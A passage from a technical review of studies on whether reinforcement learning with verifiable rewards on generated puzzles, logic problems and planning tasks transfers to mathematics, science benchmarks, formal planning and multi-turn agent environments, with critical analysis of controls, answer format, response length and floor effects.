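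Wang and Heckel infer that many published gains reflect familiarity with the task rather than better reasoning. But the practice they give the models is itself RL on mathematics. Its second stage lasts 300 steps with four questions each, and a model learns from about 38,000 of its own responses. If RLVR teaches a model to check its work, this practice could teach the starting model to do the same. The equal scores would then show that a short course of RL without an answer key works about as well as the published training, which could still have improved reasoning.

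Rewarding the model's most common answer helps on questions where that answer is already correct, but makes mistakes more frequent where it is wrong. This practice should therefore mostly make the model more consistent, which is closer to elicitation than to learning new methods. But checking also makes answers more consistent, so the reward could strengthen the habit of checking too.

The fairest way to test transfer with this method would be to let both models practise in the held-out domain. For example, an evaluator could let a mathematics-trained model and its starting model practise on legal questions, then compare them on other legal questions. If the mathematics-trained model kept its lead, familiarity with the test could no longer explain it, and the case for transfer would be much stronger. If the lead vanished, the mathematics training might have taught only how to handle test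 questions, or it might have taught a useful general habit that the starting model also learned from the legal practice. Wang and Heckel's clinical experiment shows that such practice is feasible outside mathematics, but it compared base models with one another and with doctors, not RL models with their starting models.

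## Training on generated problems with controlled difficulty

Researchers can train an RL model on puzzles that a program generates and then test it on mathematics, so that the model doesn't benefit from having practiced the tested subject during RL. The program can write a new puzzle for every training example, compute its exact answer, and make the puzzles harder by a known amount, for example by requiring a longer proof.

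These advantages apply only to the training data. Most such studies still measure transfer on benchmarks like MATH-500, AIME and GPQA, where contamination and answer format can produce gains regardless of which problems the model trained on.

Exact checking also depends on a correct program. In *Reasoning Core*, Sileo, Lacombe and Kachler (2026) audited two popular puzzle collections and confirmed serious defects in 13 of the 105 tasks in Reasoning Gym and in nine generators in SynLogic. One Reasoning Gym scorer gave full marks to any non-empty answer. SynLogic's generator for futoshiki, a number puzzle with "greater than" and "less than" signs between cells, chose each sign at random regardless of the solution, so with the usual four signs, only about 6% of its stored solutions satisfy all of them. Training on tasks like these may not reward correct reasoning.

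### How ScaleLogic builds a problem

*How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a problem generator called ScaleLogic. Each problem lists facts and rules, then four candidate statements, exactly one of which follows from the facts.

The generator works backwards from a conclusion, such as "Alice is a mammal". It adds a rule that would prove the conclusion, such as "if Alice has fur and is a vertebrate, then Alice is a mammal". It then adds rules that would prove those two conditions, and continues until the proof has the required depth. The statements at the bottom of this proof tree become the given facts. Each new condition uses a word that appears nowhere else, so every conclusion has only one proof.

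The generator builds four proof trees and leaves one intact. In each of the others, it picks one fact or rule at random from anywhere in the tree and either deletes it or, if the logic includes "not", reverses part of it, for instance by changing "is" to "is not". This breaks the only proof, so the conclusion no longer follows. The generator then adds a few distracting rules, shuffles the list and replaces words like "mammal" with random five-letter strings, so knowledge about animals doesn't help. Wang and colleagues ran an automated theorem prover on 1,000 problems from each setting, and it confirmed all the answers.

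Depth and expressiveness can vary separately. Depth is the number of steps from the facts to the conclusion. Expressiveness is the range of logical words that the rules may use. The simplest of the five settings has only if-then rules, and the others add "and", "not", "or" and finally rules about everyone, such as "anyone who is a cat is a mammal". The number of training steps that a model needed to reach 90% accuracy followed a power law:

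steps ∝ depth^γ

The exponent γ was 1.05 with if-then rules alone and 2.60 in the richest setting. Doubling the depth therefore roughly doubled the training needed in the simplest logic and multiplied it by about six in the richest. The trained models could also solve deeper problems than any they had practised, but models trained up to depth 12 or 14 were close to guessing at about three times that depth.

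### Gains on eight benchmarks

The starting model was Qwen3-4B with its thinking mode off. Training it on the richest logic up to depth 14 raised its average across six mathematics and two science benchmarks from 49.4% to 60.1%, a gain of 10.66 points.

| Benchmark | Before training | After training to depth 8 | After training to depth 14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 83.9% | 88.2% | 91.5% |
| AMC 2023 | 65.0% | 78.1% | 80.6% |
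| AIME 2024 | 21.7% | 35.0% | 43.8% |
| AIME 2025 | 20.0% | 25.0% | 31.3% |
| Minerva | 40.2% | 41.7% | 43.7% |
| OlympiadBench | 53.3% | 58.9% | 64.4% |
| GPQA-Diamond | 42.6% | 46.3% | 48.2% |
| MMLU-Pro (science and technology) | 68.5% | 72.5% | 77.0% |

More than half of the average gain comes from the AMC and AIME tests, which have only 100 questions between them, but the other five benchmarks also improved by an average of 7.3 points. The starting scores look believable, unlike many in earlier studies. The model began well above chance on GPQA and already solved most of MATH-500. Format is a less likely explanation for the gain than usual, because the training prompt specified answers between tags, while the test prompts specified answers in a box. A larger model, Qwen3-8B, gained 9.6 points.

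The kind of logic mattered as well as the amount of training. After about 100 training steps, the gain ranged from 2.3 points with if-then rules to 6.3 points with the richest logic. Training on 3-SAT, a puzzle in which the solver looks for true-or-false values that satisfy a list of conditions, also worked. When Wang and colleagues trained the same model on it, the average reached 54.2%, compared with 55.7% after ScaleLogic training to depth 8. These look like single runs, so the 1.5-point difference is too small to show that ScaleLogic is better.

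### Controls with other rewards and with SFT

To find out what caused the gains, Wang and colleagues trained three more copies of Qwen3-4B on the same depth-8 problems. One received random rewards, and one received a reward for using the right format, whatever the answer. The third learned by SFT from correct, step-by-step proofs found by a search program. It trained on about 200,000 examples, to match the number of responses in the RL run.

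| Training | Accuracy on ScaleLogic | Average on eight benchmarks | Change (points) | Response length at end of training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.4% | 49.4% | | 1,700 tokens |
| RL, correct answers | 90.3% | 55.7% | +6.3 | 5,600 tokens |
| RL, format only | 37.4% | 49.4% | 0.0 | 900 tokens |
| RL, random rewards | 32.2% | 48.1% | −1.3 | 1,200 tokens |
| SFT on proofs | 97.3% | 24.1% | −25.3 | |

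Only correct rewards raised the benchmark scores. The random and format-only runs show that seeing the problems, practicing the answer format, and the general drift RL causes were not enough. This model therefore differed from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which improved on MATH-500 under almost any reward. On zebra puzzles, too, correct rewards raised accuracy from 64.7% to 75.1%, while the other two rewards lowered it slightly. However, the controls match the depth-8 run, which gained 6.3 points, and not the depth-14 run behind the headline figure. Random-reward runs can also differ greatly from one another, as they did with OLMo-2, so a single run is a weak control.

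The SFT result is harder to interpret. This copy scored highest of all on ScaleLogic, so learning to solve the puzzles doesn't guarantee transfer. But its GPQA score fell to 9.2%, far below the 25% expected from guessing. If its readable answers were at least as accurate as guesses, at most 37% of its responses contained one. Part of the 25-point loss therefore probably came from failing to answer in the requested form. The copy had learned to write short proofs and put the conclusion between tags, and it may have kept doing so on GPQA. SFT damaged the model enough to hide any benefit from learning the logic.

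### Longer answers as an explanation

Responses grew to more than three times their original length under correct rewards but shrank under the other two rewards, as the last column of the table shows. Wang and colleagues gave every model the same limit of 8,192 tokens on the benchmarks, but no control model's responses were as long as the successful model's. The gain could therefore come from learning to reason about logic or from learning to write longer responses.

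The link between expressiveness and transfer has the same problem, because the logic that transferred best also produced longer responses. In the if-then setting, the total number of tokens the model generated during training grew with depth at the same rate as the number of steps, which suggests that deeper problems did not make its responses much longer. In the most expressive setting, the number of tokens grew faster than the number of steps.

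Qwen3-4B's thinking mode makes this explanation more plausible, because RL on hard puzzles may have turned some of the model's existing long reasoning back on. Testing the untrained model in thinking mode with the same token limit would be informative and take little compute, as would a training run that rewards long responses regardless of the answer.

There is some evidence that the extra text was useful and not padding. Wang and colleagues used a theorem prover to check the statements in 1,768 correct responses to ScaleLogic problems. Each response contained about 50 statements, and 94.6% of all the statements followed from the given facts, even though the reward depended only on the final answer. One MATH-500 problem illustrates how this might help elsewhere. It asks how many whole numbers k between −500 and 500 give the equation log(kx) = 2 log(x + 2) exactly one solution. The starting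 model covered only the case where the resulting quadratic has a single root, and got the problem wrong in all eight attempts. The RL model also covered the case where the quadratic has two roots but only one is allowed in the original equation, and got the problem right in seven of eight attempts.

A model could plausibly learn from logic puzzles to look for missing cases. But models also do this when they reason for longer, and Wang and colleagues chose the example to illustrate their point.

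### Transfer between generated tasks

Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Gym*, describe a library of more than 100 problem generators, grouped into categories such as algebra, graphs and games. They trained copies of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with GRPO on one category each and tested them on others. Both sides of the comparison use generated problems, so memorised test questions are not a concern. These are all the scores they report, with a dash for the combinations they leave out:

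| Tested on | Before | After algebra | After algorithms | After logic | After games |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra | 23.8% | – | 52.9% | – | 45.6% |
| Algorithms | 13.5% | 20.7% | – | 16.4% | – |
| ARC (grid puzzles) | 6.5% | 4.2% | – | – | 4.3% |
| Arithmetic | 29.6% | 46.1% | 45.2% | – | – |
| Cognition | 11.6% | – | – | 24.9% | 24.7% |
| Games | 8.4% | 9.2% | – | 7.6% | – |
| Geometry | 0.8% | – | 23.2% | – | 6.8% |
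| Graphs | 19.8% | – | – | 28.9% | 22.5% |

Thirteen of the 16 scores rose, some by more than 20 points. Stojanovski and colleagues call this strong evidence that RLVR develops transferable reasoning. The evidence would be stronger with a control for format. A correct answer earned a reward of 1 and proper formatting earned another 0.2, and the reward rose sharply at the start of training as the models learned the format. The table counts only correct answers, but the geometry score before training was 0.8%, low enough to suggest that the scorer missed some correct answers because of their format.

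The games column is the most suspicious. Training on games added 22 points in algebra but barely taught the model to play the games. In a companion experiment, a model trained on several games solved 3.3% of the problems from a new game, up from zero. Stojanovski and colleagues suggest that skill at satisfying constraints carried over, but the model had acquired very little of that skill. A habit of finishing with a readable answer is a better explanation, since the model could learn it without learning to play the games.

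The scoring may also make the gains look larger. Stojanovski and colleagues label their measure "Acc@3" and use three runs per evaluation. If Acc@3 counts the best of three attempts, the scores are closer to pass@3 than to pass@1. In that case, if all the algebra problems were equally hard, a rise from 23.8% to 52.9% would correspond to a rise from about 9% to 22% for a single answer, or 13 points instead of 29. If Acc@3 is the average of the three runs, the scores don't need this correction.

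Results on ordinary benchmarks are consistent with the same suspicion. After training on generated algebra, arithmetic and geometry problems, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct gained 9.7 points on MATH, where the prompt had no worked examples, but only 0.5 on GSM8K, where it had eight. Those examples may already have shown the model how to answer before training. A Llama model of the same size gained about one point on MATH and half a point on GSM8K.

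### From puzzles to olympiad mathematics

In a study from May 2026, Maniparambil, Karuvally and colleagues (2026), in *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary*, trained a 7B model on puzzles and tested it on hard mathematics. They started from a version of OLMo 3 that had learned to follow instructions but had no RL training. It couldn't solve the four kinds of puzzle at all, so RL would have had no correct answers to reward. The researchers therefore began with SFT on correct puzzle solutions from a much stronger DeepSeek model. They then applied RL in two versions, one with an ordinary reward and one with a novelty bonus:

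reward for a correct response = ordinary reward + 0.1 × z

Here z measures how unlikely the response is under the SFT model, relative to other correct responses to the same puzzle. It is based on the response's 100 least likely tokens and limited to between −2 and 2. Wrong responses get no bonus. The bonus is meant to stop RL from converging on a single way of solving the puzzles.

| Stage | AIME 2025, pass@1 | AIME 2025, pass@32 | OlymMATH-Hard, pass@1 | OlymMATH-Hard, pass@32 |
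|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 9.4% | 34.0% | 1.5% | 16.0% |
| After SFT on puzzles | 27.0% | 73.1% | 2.7% | 23.0% |
| After ordinary RL | 29.6% | 75.4% | 2.8% | 29.0% |
| After RL with novelty bonus | 28.5% | 76.7% | 3.2% | 36.0% |

On AIME 2025, SFT provided 17.6 of the 20.2 points the model gained by the end of ordinary RL. The pattern was almost the same on the easier half of OlymMATH, a set of olympiad problems. Most of the transfer from puzzles to mathematics thus came from imitating a stronger model's reasoning. Format alone can't easily explain this transfer, because pass@32, which is less sensitive to format, more than doubled. Longer reasoning could explain it, since the average response on OlymMATH-Hard went from about three identifiable pieces of reasoning to about 20, with more checking and more tentative guesses.

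SFT had the opposite effect in the ScaleLogic experiment, although neither set of training solutions contained any mathematics. The difference probably comes from the text the models imitated. ScaleLogic's proofs were short and had no wrong steps, while the DeepSeek solutions were thousands of tokens long and included false starts. A model can learn the habit of trying things and checking them without RL, and that habit can transfer to mathematics.

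The gain from RL was mainly in pass@32 on OlymMATH-Hard, and the evidence for it is weak. Each model gave 32 responses to each of the test's 100 problems. Of the 3,200 responses per model, 86 were correct after SFT, 91 after ordinary RL and 104 after RL with the bonus. The model trained with the bonus solved 16 problems that the ordinary RL model missed, and missed nine that the ordinary RL model solved. If the two models were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur about 23% of the time. The comparison also favours the bonus because the researchers reported that run at the checkpoint with the best mathematics score but chose the ordinary run's checkpoint by its puzzle scores.

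Maniparambil and colleagues used a classifier to measure how RL changed the model's reasoning. On OlymMATH-Hard, ordinary RL doubled the typical length of an unbroken run of setting up, calculating and checking. But the model proposed 70% fewer tentative hypotheses per response and abandoned an approach 80% less often. The bonus restored much of both behaviors, and they argue that this is why it led to extra solutions. However, only three of the 24 correct responses to the 16 newly solved problems contained the recovery patterns they were looking for.

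The drop in backtracking is more relevant to planning. If planning involves comparing alternatives and giving up on bad ones, ordinary RL on puzzles made the model do less of it in mathematics, at least in its written reasoning. Picking better approaches would reduce the need to backtrack, but that can't be the main reason for the drop on problems where the model fails 97% of the time.

### When the starting model is too weak

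Generated problems also let researchers vary what has to transfer. In *Generalization of RLVR Using Causal Reasoning as a Testbed*, Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) generated networks of ten yes-or-no variables that influence one another, with all the probabilities given, and asked three types of question about them. An association question asks how likely one variable is to have a particular value after someone observes another variable. An intervention question asks the same after someone forces the other variable to a value. A counterfactual question asks what would have happened if a variable had had a different value, given what did happen. Answers had to be correct to about two decimal places.

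The researchers trained Qwen2.5-Instruct models with 3, 7 and 32 billion parameters on one of three types of question and tested them on all three types. For the two larger models, RLVR transferred better to the other types than SFT did. It also did better on questions with more variables, while SFT was often better on simple ones. With 3B models, RLVR's advantage disappeared. When models were trained and tested on counterfactual questions, RLVR did worse than SFT at every size.

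Reading the responses suggested why. To answer most of these questions, a model has to sum over the possible values of other variables. The 7B and 32B models learned to do this one or two variables at a time, which makes mistakes less likely than computing one large sum. They also made fewer errors in probability theory. The 3B models tried to do the sums before training but rarely succeeded, and after RLVR they mostly stated an answer without calculating. Because RLVR reinforces whatever works for a given model, it can teach a weak model to guess.

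A lack of transfer in a small model is therefore weak evidence about larger ones. The same caution applies to Reasoning Gym, whose transfer experiments used the same 3B model.

The comparison with SFT is of limited use because the main SFT models answered without written reasoning. On association and intervention questions, the untrained 32B model did better with reasoning than its SFT version did without it. Much of RLVR's advantage may therefore come from written reasoning, regardless of the training method. The different types of causal questions are also closely related, so transfer between them is near transfer.

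### Supervised training on generated problems

The main experiment in *Reasoning Core*, published in August 2026, is useful for measuring what generated problems contribute by themselves. It used SFT rather than RL, so it can't show what transfers from RLVR. Sileo and colleagues trained a 3B pretrained model on ordinary text and instructions, then repeated the training with 20% of the tokens replaced by generated problems and short answers. They compared four collections, with the same share of tokens and number of updates for each, over five runs with different random seeds.

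| Generated data | DROP | LogiQA | ARC-Challenge | BBH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.1 | 46.8 | 50.7 | 43.6 |
| Reasoning Core | 41.7 | 47.8 | 51.3 | 45.3 |
| Reasoning Gym | 39.2 | 46.7 | 51.1 | 40.7 |
| SynLogic | 32.5 | 47.1 | 49.7 | 41.6 |
| Procedural Warmup | 31.3 | 47.7 | 49.1 | 42.3 |

The only large gains are on DROP, where the model answers questions about a passage with a number or a few words. The problems in Reasoning Core also have short answers, so the model may have learned to answer briefly. On the other three tests, the best collection added at most two points, and three of the four collections lowered the score on BBH. Adding generated problems to the training data isn't enough by itself to improve reasoning in other fields.

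Sileo and colleagues also tried replacing the short answers with full transcripts of a correct algorithm, such as every step of a search for the shortest path through a graph. Training on the transcripts was consistently worse for transfer than training on the answers alone. This is another reason to doubt that SFT on ScaleLogic's proofs was a fair comparison with RL. SFT on solutions that show a model exploring, like those from DeepSeek, would be a harder test for RL.

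Sileo and colleagues ran one small RL comparison, training Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with GRPO once on Reasoning Core and once on Reasoning Gym. The Reasoning Core model scored 62.5% on MMLU after training, while the Reasoning Gym model scored 43.2%, lower than before training. They treat the gap as only illustrative, because it may be due to instability in the Reasoning Gym run. Stojanovski and colleagues had trained the same starting model on a different set of Reasoning Gym tasks and found gains in almost every evaluation they ran.

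## Tests of whether planning itself transfers

A gain that remains after all these controls may still not come from better planning. A model can improve at mathematics by making fewer arithmetic errors, or at logic by checking more cases. To test whether planning transfers, researchers need held-out tasks that a model can solve only by planning, and a definition of planning that identifies those tasks.

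### A definition that researchers can test

Planning is choosing a sequence of actions by their predicted consequences, under rules that a tester can state anew. In the puzzle game Sokoban, for example, a player pushes boxes onto targets but cannot pull them. *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (Liu, Guan and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example in which the box is directly above the player and the target is one row higher than the box and two columns to the left. Five moves solve it: up, right, up, left, left. Moving up twice at the start pushes the box against the top wall, and no later move can bring it down. The player has to foresee this before making the second move. The language model in the example wrote a paragraph about getting the box to the target and then chose "right", which led into a wall.

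Fresh rules are meant to stop a model from relying on recall. In Blocksworld, a standard planning problem about rearranging stacks of blocks, putting every block on the table and rebuilding from there always works. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro often did this. A model that knows this method hardly needs to predict anything. If the tester adds a rule that the table holds only three blocks, the method can fail, and the model then has to find another.

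Multiple-choice questions about plans are a weaker test. A model can pick the right option without constructing a plan. Its score can also rise just because it states its choice more readably, as probably happened in the 55-point rise on ACPBench that Huan and colleagues reported.

Formal planning problems fit the definition better. They are usually written in PDDL, with one file for the domain (the possible actions, what each requires and what it changes) and another for the problem (the objects, the starting state and the goal). A validator such as VAL then runs a plan step by step and checks that every action was allowed and that the goal was reached. It accepts any plan that works, but guessing almost never produces one.

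Some tasks also separate looking ahead from picking whatever seems best at each step. *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* (2026) uses questions that a model answers by following links through a graph of facts, with "myopic traps" where the best-looking link leads to a bad region. Models that chose one link at a time often fell into these traps, starting with the first decision, and keeping several paths open helped only a little. Simulating a few steps ahead before choosing held up much better as the paths got longer. If training teaches a model to plan, the model should fall into fewer of these traps afterward.

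### Better steps or better plans

A good plan can still fail because the model makes a mistake while carrying it out. Suppose a task takes 20 steps, and a model gets each one right 95% of the time, independently of the others and with no chance to correct an error. It completes the task about 36% of the time (0.95²⁰). If training raises the accuracy of each step to 98% but doesn't change the model's choice of plan, the success rate rises to about 67%.

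More generally,

success = q × p^L

where q is the chance that the chosen plan would work if the model carried it out perfectly, p is the accuracy of each step and L is the number of steps in the plan. Only q and L reflect the choice of plan. In the example q is 1. If success rises from 36% to 54%, the model may have found a 12-step plan instead of a 20-step one, or it may have kept the old plan and raised its step accuracy to 97%. The success rate is the same in both cases, so a tester has to measure step accuracy and plan length separately. The first is easy to measure by handing the model a plan and asking it to carry it out, and the second by comparing its plans with the shortest possible ones. (ScaleLogic's proof depth measures only length, since each conclusion there has a single proof.)

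Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) ran a test of the first kind in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. They gave models a list of words with a number for each, then named one word after another and asked for the running total. The task required no planning or recall from training. Without written reasoning, Qwen3-32B was almost perfect on the first step, but fewer than half of its runs were still free of errors by step 15. DeepSeek-V3, also without written reasoning, couldn't complete four steps in a single response, while DeepSeek-R1 completed over 100.

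The researchers supplied the plan, so none of that difference comes from planning. Much of it may not come from R1's training either, because R1 could write down intermediate totals and V3 could not. But it shows how much better one model can do than another on long tasks without choosing better actions.

The formula is also too simple, since step accuracy fell as the tasks went on. This happened partly because models made more mistakes after seeing their own earlier ones, which Sinha and colleagues confirmed by planting errors in the record of previous answers. Reasoning models did not have this weakness, so RL might also help models complete longer tasks by making them less sensitive to their own mistakes.

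### Ten familiar domains and two new ones

Belcamino, Attolino and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization Gap in LLM Planning*, tested whether a model fine-tuned on some formal planning domains could plan in others. They generated 4,000 problems in each of ten PDDL domains, including Blocksworld, a ferry and a car park, and solved them with a classical planner (an ordinary search program). After three passes of SFT on these solutions, Qwen3-1.7B, a small model, wrote valid plans for 82.9% of 1,000 new problems from the same ten domains. It solved none of 500 problems from two other domains, Rover and Briefcase.

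They also tried RL, with VAL checking the plans. The untrained model would almost never have earned a reward, so they started from a model that had completed one pass of SFT and wrote valid plans 51.9% of the time. It wrote three plans for each problem. A plan earned 1 if it reached the goal, 0.1 if all its actions were legal but it missed the goal, and −0.1 if it included an illegal action. Unreadable text earned 0. One pass of this training raised the success rate in the familiar domains to 78.1%, but the rate in the two new domains remained at zero.

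To find out what the model had learned, the researchers repeated the SFT with two changes that leave the logic of every problem intact. In the renaming test, they replaced the names of actions, objects and conditions with symbols such as a_0 and p_3, chosen anew for each problem, in both training and testing. In the rewriting test, they removed timestamps and brackets from the plans, and a program restored them before VAL checked the plans. The RL run also used this compact form. The table shows the averages and the four domains that changed most or were hardest.

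| Domain | SFT | SFT, renamed | SFT, compact plans | SFT then RL, compact plans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 90% | 100% | 4% | 92% |
| Maintenance | 98% | 0% | 99% | 98% |
| Parking | 56% | 45% | 62% | 14% |
| Satellite | 16% | 13% | 16% | 34% |
| Average of all ten | 82.9% | 71.4% | 72.2% | 78.1% |
| Rover and Briefcase | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Both changes lowered the average by more than ten points, and Belcamino and colleagues conclude that the model's competence depends heavily on surface form. But a single domain accounts for most of each drop. Excluding Maintenance, renaming lowered the average only from 81.2% to 79.3%, and excluding Blocksworld, rewriting lowered it only from 82.1% to 79.8%. A large drop in one domain may also reflect chance variation in training. The ordinary model's Blocksworld score was 96% after one pass of SFT, 50% after two and 90% after three, and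 the researchers ran each version only once.

Renaming had little effect in the other nine domains, which is arguably the more interesting result. The model couldn't have been matching names to remembered plans, because the names were different in every problem. It could still have recognised a familiar domain from its structure and applied the method that worked there. A model that does this would succeed on renamed problems and fail completely in new domains, as this one did.

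### What a score of zero can hide

With 500 failures in 500 attempts, the true success rate in the new domains is very probably below 1%. Some skill may still have transferred, because VAL counts a nearly correct plan as a failure. A model that gets each step right 80% of the time would complete a 30-step plan about once in 800 attempts. If training had raised its step accuracy from 60% to 80%, it would probably have scored zero both before and after. This is a floor effect, in which a test is so hard that differences in skill don't show in the score. Easier problems, or a count of the goal conditions each plan achieves, would reveal some of these differences.

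Most of the failed plans had correct syntax and few illegal actions, but they looped or wandered without getting closer to the goal. So the model could read unfamiliar rules well enough to act legally, but it couldn't choose actions that led toward the goal, which is the planning part by the definition above. This evidence comes from reading outputs, without any counts. The reward may also have encouraged wandering, since a legal plan that made no progress earned more than one that headed toward the goal but included a single illegal action. The reward can't be the main cause, though, because the models trained only by SFT wandered too.

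The experiment is weak evidence about larger models. Qwen3-1.7B is very small, and its training examples went straight from the problem to the plan, without the written reasoning that other RL models use. SFT before RL may have fixed habits that RL could not undo. Ten training domains may also be too few to teach a general method. The study does show that a model can have a high success rate on new problems in familiar domains, even with a perfect checker and renamed symbols, and still solve no problems under new rules.

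### Renamed problems and stronger models

Larger models also have trouble with names they haven't trained on. *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* (Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi, 2026) tested Qwen2.5-72B on the same 40 Blocksworld problems while replacing more and more of the names with meaningless ones. The model solved 27 with the ordinary names and 16 with all of them replaced, although the shortest solutions were just as long. The additional failures were malformed or illegal actions. The new names evidently made individual steps harder to get right, but it is unclear whether they also led to worse plans. The sample is also small, and the model is old.

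Corrêa and colleagues ran a much harder version. They generated 360 new problems in eight domains from a 2023 planning competition, some with hundreds of blocks and solutions of more than 1,000 steps, then made a second copy with random strings for all the names. These are the numbers of problems solved:

| Solver | Ordinary names | Random names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
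| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Best classical planner | 234 | 234 |

Stronger models lost less performance from renaming. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved only 14 fewer problems with random names, and still did about as well as the best classical planner.

Recall could still explain some of this success, since Gemini often identified the original domain from its structure in its written reasoning. For instance, it recognised Sokoban from a grid with objects to push. It identified the original in four of the eight domains and never in the other four. But after renaming, it solved seven fewer problems in each group, so recognition gave no visible advantage. This is reassuring but not conclusive, because a model can recognise a domain without mentioning it in its reasoning.

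These results leave little doubt that the best language models can solve hard planning problems, but they don't show that the models learned to do so from RLVR in another field. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 differ in far more than RL, and OpenAI may have trained GPT-5 on planning problems directly. Corrêa and colleagues think GPT-5's lead probably comes from its training for reasoning. That is plausible, but testing it would require comparing the same model before and after RL. DeepSeek-R1 would suit such a test because its starting model is public, but the comparison doesn't include that starting model.

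Older renamed tests have become too easy for strong models. On four PlanBench sets, two of them with disguised names, Gemini 3 Flash averaged about 97% without any help, according to *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025). Scores near the maximum hide improvement, as scores near zero do. GPT-5 mini averaged 76.6%, so the same sets can still measure gains in smaller models.

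One RL study does report a large gain on renamed problems. In *From Solver Feedback to Faithful Plans*, Zhang, Mao and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B to translate planning problems from ordinary language into PDDL, with rewards based on whether a classical planner could solve the translation. The system solved 71% of the problems in Mystery Blocksworld, a renamed version of Blocksworld, compared with 37% for an earlier method that used GPT-4o. But the classical planner does all the searching, so the model had learned to describe these problems rather than to plan.

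The same model also scored 48% on planning trips and 40% on scheduling meetings, neither of which it was trained on. GPT-4o with step-by-step prompting scored 8% and 34%. The trip result would be strong evidence of transfer if the untrained Qwen2.5-7B had also scored close to 8%, but the 8% comes from a different model. The six-point lead in scheduling is within the margin of error.

### Agents that act over many turns

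An agent receives a description of its surroundings, takes one action, sees the result and continues. Such tasks are closer to the agentic planning that Carlsmith is concerned with, because the plan determines what the system does. Liu and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with GRPO in one environment at a time and tested it in all of them:

- ALFWorld, a simulated household where the agent finds and moves objects
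- WebShop, an online shop where it looks for a product that matches a description
- Sokoban, with a single box
- SciWorld, a simulated laboratory with simple experiments

The original model almost never succeeded in WebShop or SciWorld, which would have hidden any losses there. The researchers therefore prepared two starting models, one with 20 steps of RL in WebShop and one that also had SFT on examples from ALFWorld, WebShop and SciWorld. The table shows success rates after 150 further steps of RL, averaged over three runs. Scores in the training environment are in bold.

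| Starting model | RL in | ALFWorld | WebShop | Sokoban | SciWorld |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without SFT | – | 25.8% | 34.4% | 12.5% | 3.1% |
| Without SFT | ALFWorld | **73.0%** | 15.2% | 14.0% | |
| Without SFT | WebShop | 10.8% | **58.0%** | 12.8% | |
| Without SFT | Sokoban | 20.5% | 15.0% | **48.5%** | |
| With SFT | – | 21.9% | 38.3% | 14.1% | 18.0% |
| With SFT | ALFWorld | **82.5%** | 30.5% | 9.8% | 10.0% |
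| With SFT | WebShop | 17.0% | **67.0%** | 9.0% | 13.8% |
| With SFT | Sokoban | 20.0% | 34.0% | **49.8%** | 13.0% |
| With SFT | SciWorld | 19.8% | 35.8% | 12.0% | **38.2%** |

Every model improved by 20 to 61 points in the environment it trained in. Of the 18 scores in other environments, 16 fell and two rose by at most 1.5 points. Training in ALFWorld didn't help in SciWorld, or vice versa, even though both involve finding and handling objects in rooms. SFT reduced the losses in the environments it covered. After RL in Sokoban, for example, the WebShop score fell by 19 points without SFT and by 4 with it. In Sokoban, which the SFT examples left out, the model with SFT lost more than the one without it.

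Training in SciWorld and Sokoban did the least damage, and training in ALFWorld did the most. Liu and colleagues link this to the amount of text describing each situation and to the environment's "planning complexity". The text ranged from about 1,600 characters in ALFWorld to 3,100 in Sokoban. They measure planning complexity by the average number of steps in an attempt, counting every failed attempt as 50 steps. Sokoban (44.0) and SciWorld (43.5) scored highest, and WebShop (33.9) scored lowest.

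The second measure mostly reflects how often the model failed. If its success rate in Sokoban was the 14% shown in the table, failures account for 43 of the 44 steps, and successful attempts took only about seven steps. The same calculation gives about 13 steps per successful attempt in ALFWorld, which ranks lower on "planning complexity". So the result may mean that hard environments preserve other skills better, whether or not the difficulty comes from planning. With only four environments, almost any property could match the ranking by chance.

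The evidence for the first property is better because the researchers changed it directly. They added irrelevant details, such as a greasy pan in the household or an advertisement in the shop, to half of the training attempts. Of the 15 scores outside the training environment, 11 were higher than with ordinary RL, some by almost ten points, but only one exceeded the starting model's score. The added details made RL less harmful to other skills, which is useful to a developer but is not transfer.

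### The agent's version of answer format

An environment parses an agent's actions much as an extractor parses a final answer. ALFWorld accepts commands like "go to cabinet 1", WebShop takes "click" followed by a button's name in square brackets, and Sokoban takes only a direction. In SciWorld, the agent fills in templates such as "move OBJ to OBJ". If the agent chooses the right action but words it wrongly, the action has no effect and the turn is wasted.

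RL also teaches these conventions. In the study by Liu and colleagues, a successful attempt received a reward of 10 and an invalid action a penalty of 0.1, so agents had an incentive to learn the commands. All four environments also required the reasoning and the action to be written between the same kinds of tags. Training in one environment could therefore raise scores in another just by getting the agent used to the tags. It could also lower scores if an agent that has spent thousands of turns writing household commands keeps writing them in a shopping task.

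Turning off written reasoning during RL seems to have caused this kind of failure. The model with SFT scored 38.3% in WebShop before RL in ALFWorld. It scored 30.5% after RL with written reasoning and 1.0% after the same training without it. Finding a product in a shop takes little planning, so a loss of planning skill is unlikely to explain the fall to almost zero. Counting invalid actions before and after training would show whether problems with the interface caused it.

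An agent can also learn habits unrelated to how commands are worded. The WebShop prompt includes advice to click a product on the current page before moving to the next, and the SciWorld prompt includes a warning not to repeat actions. WebShop training allowed 15 steps per attempt, while ALFWorld and SciWorld allowed 50. An agent that has learned to follow such advice, or to finish quickly, may do worse elsewhere even if it predicts the consequences of its actions as well as before. The losses in the table therefore show that performance fell, but they are weak evidence that planning itself got worse.

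### From games to other tasks

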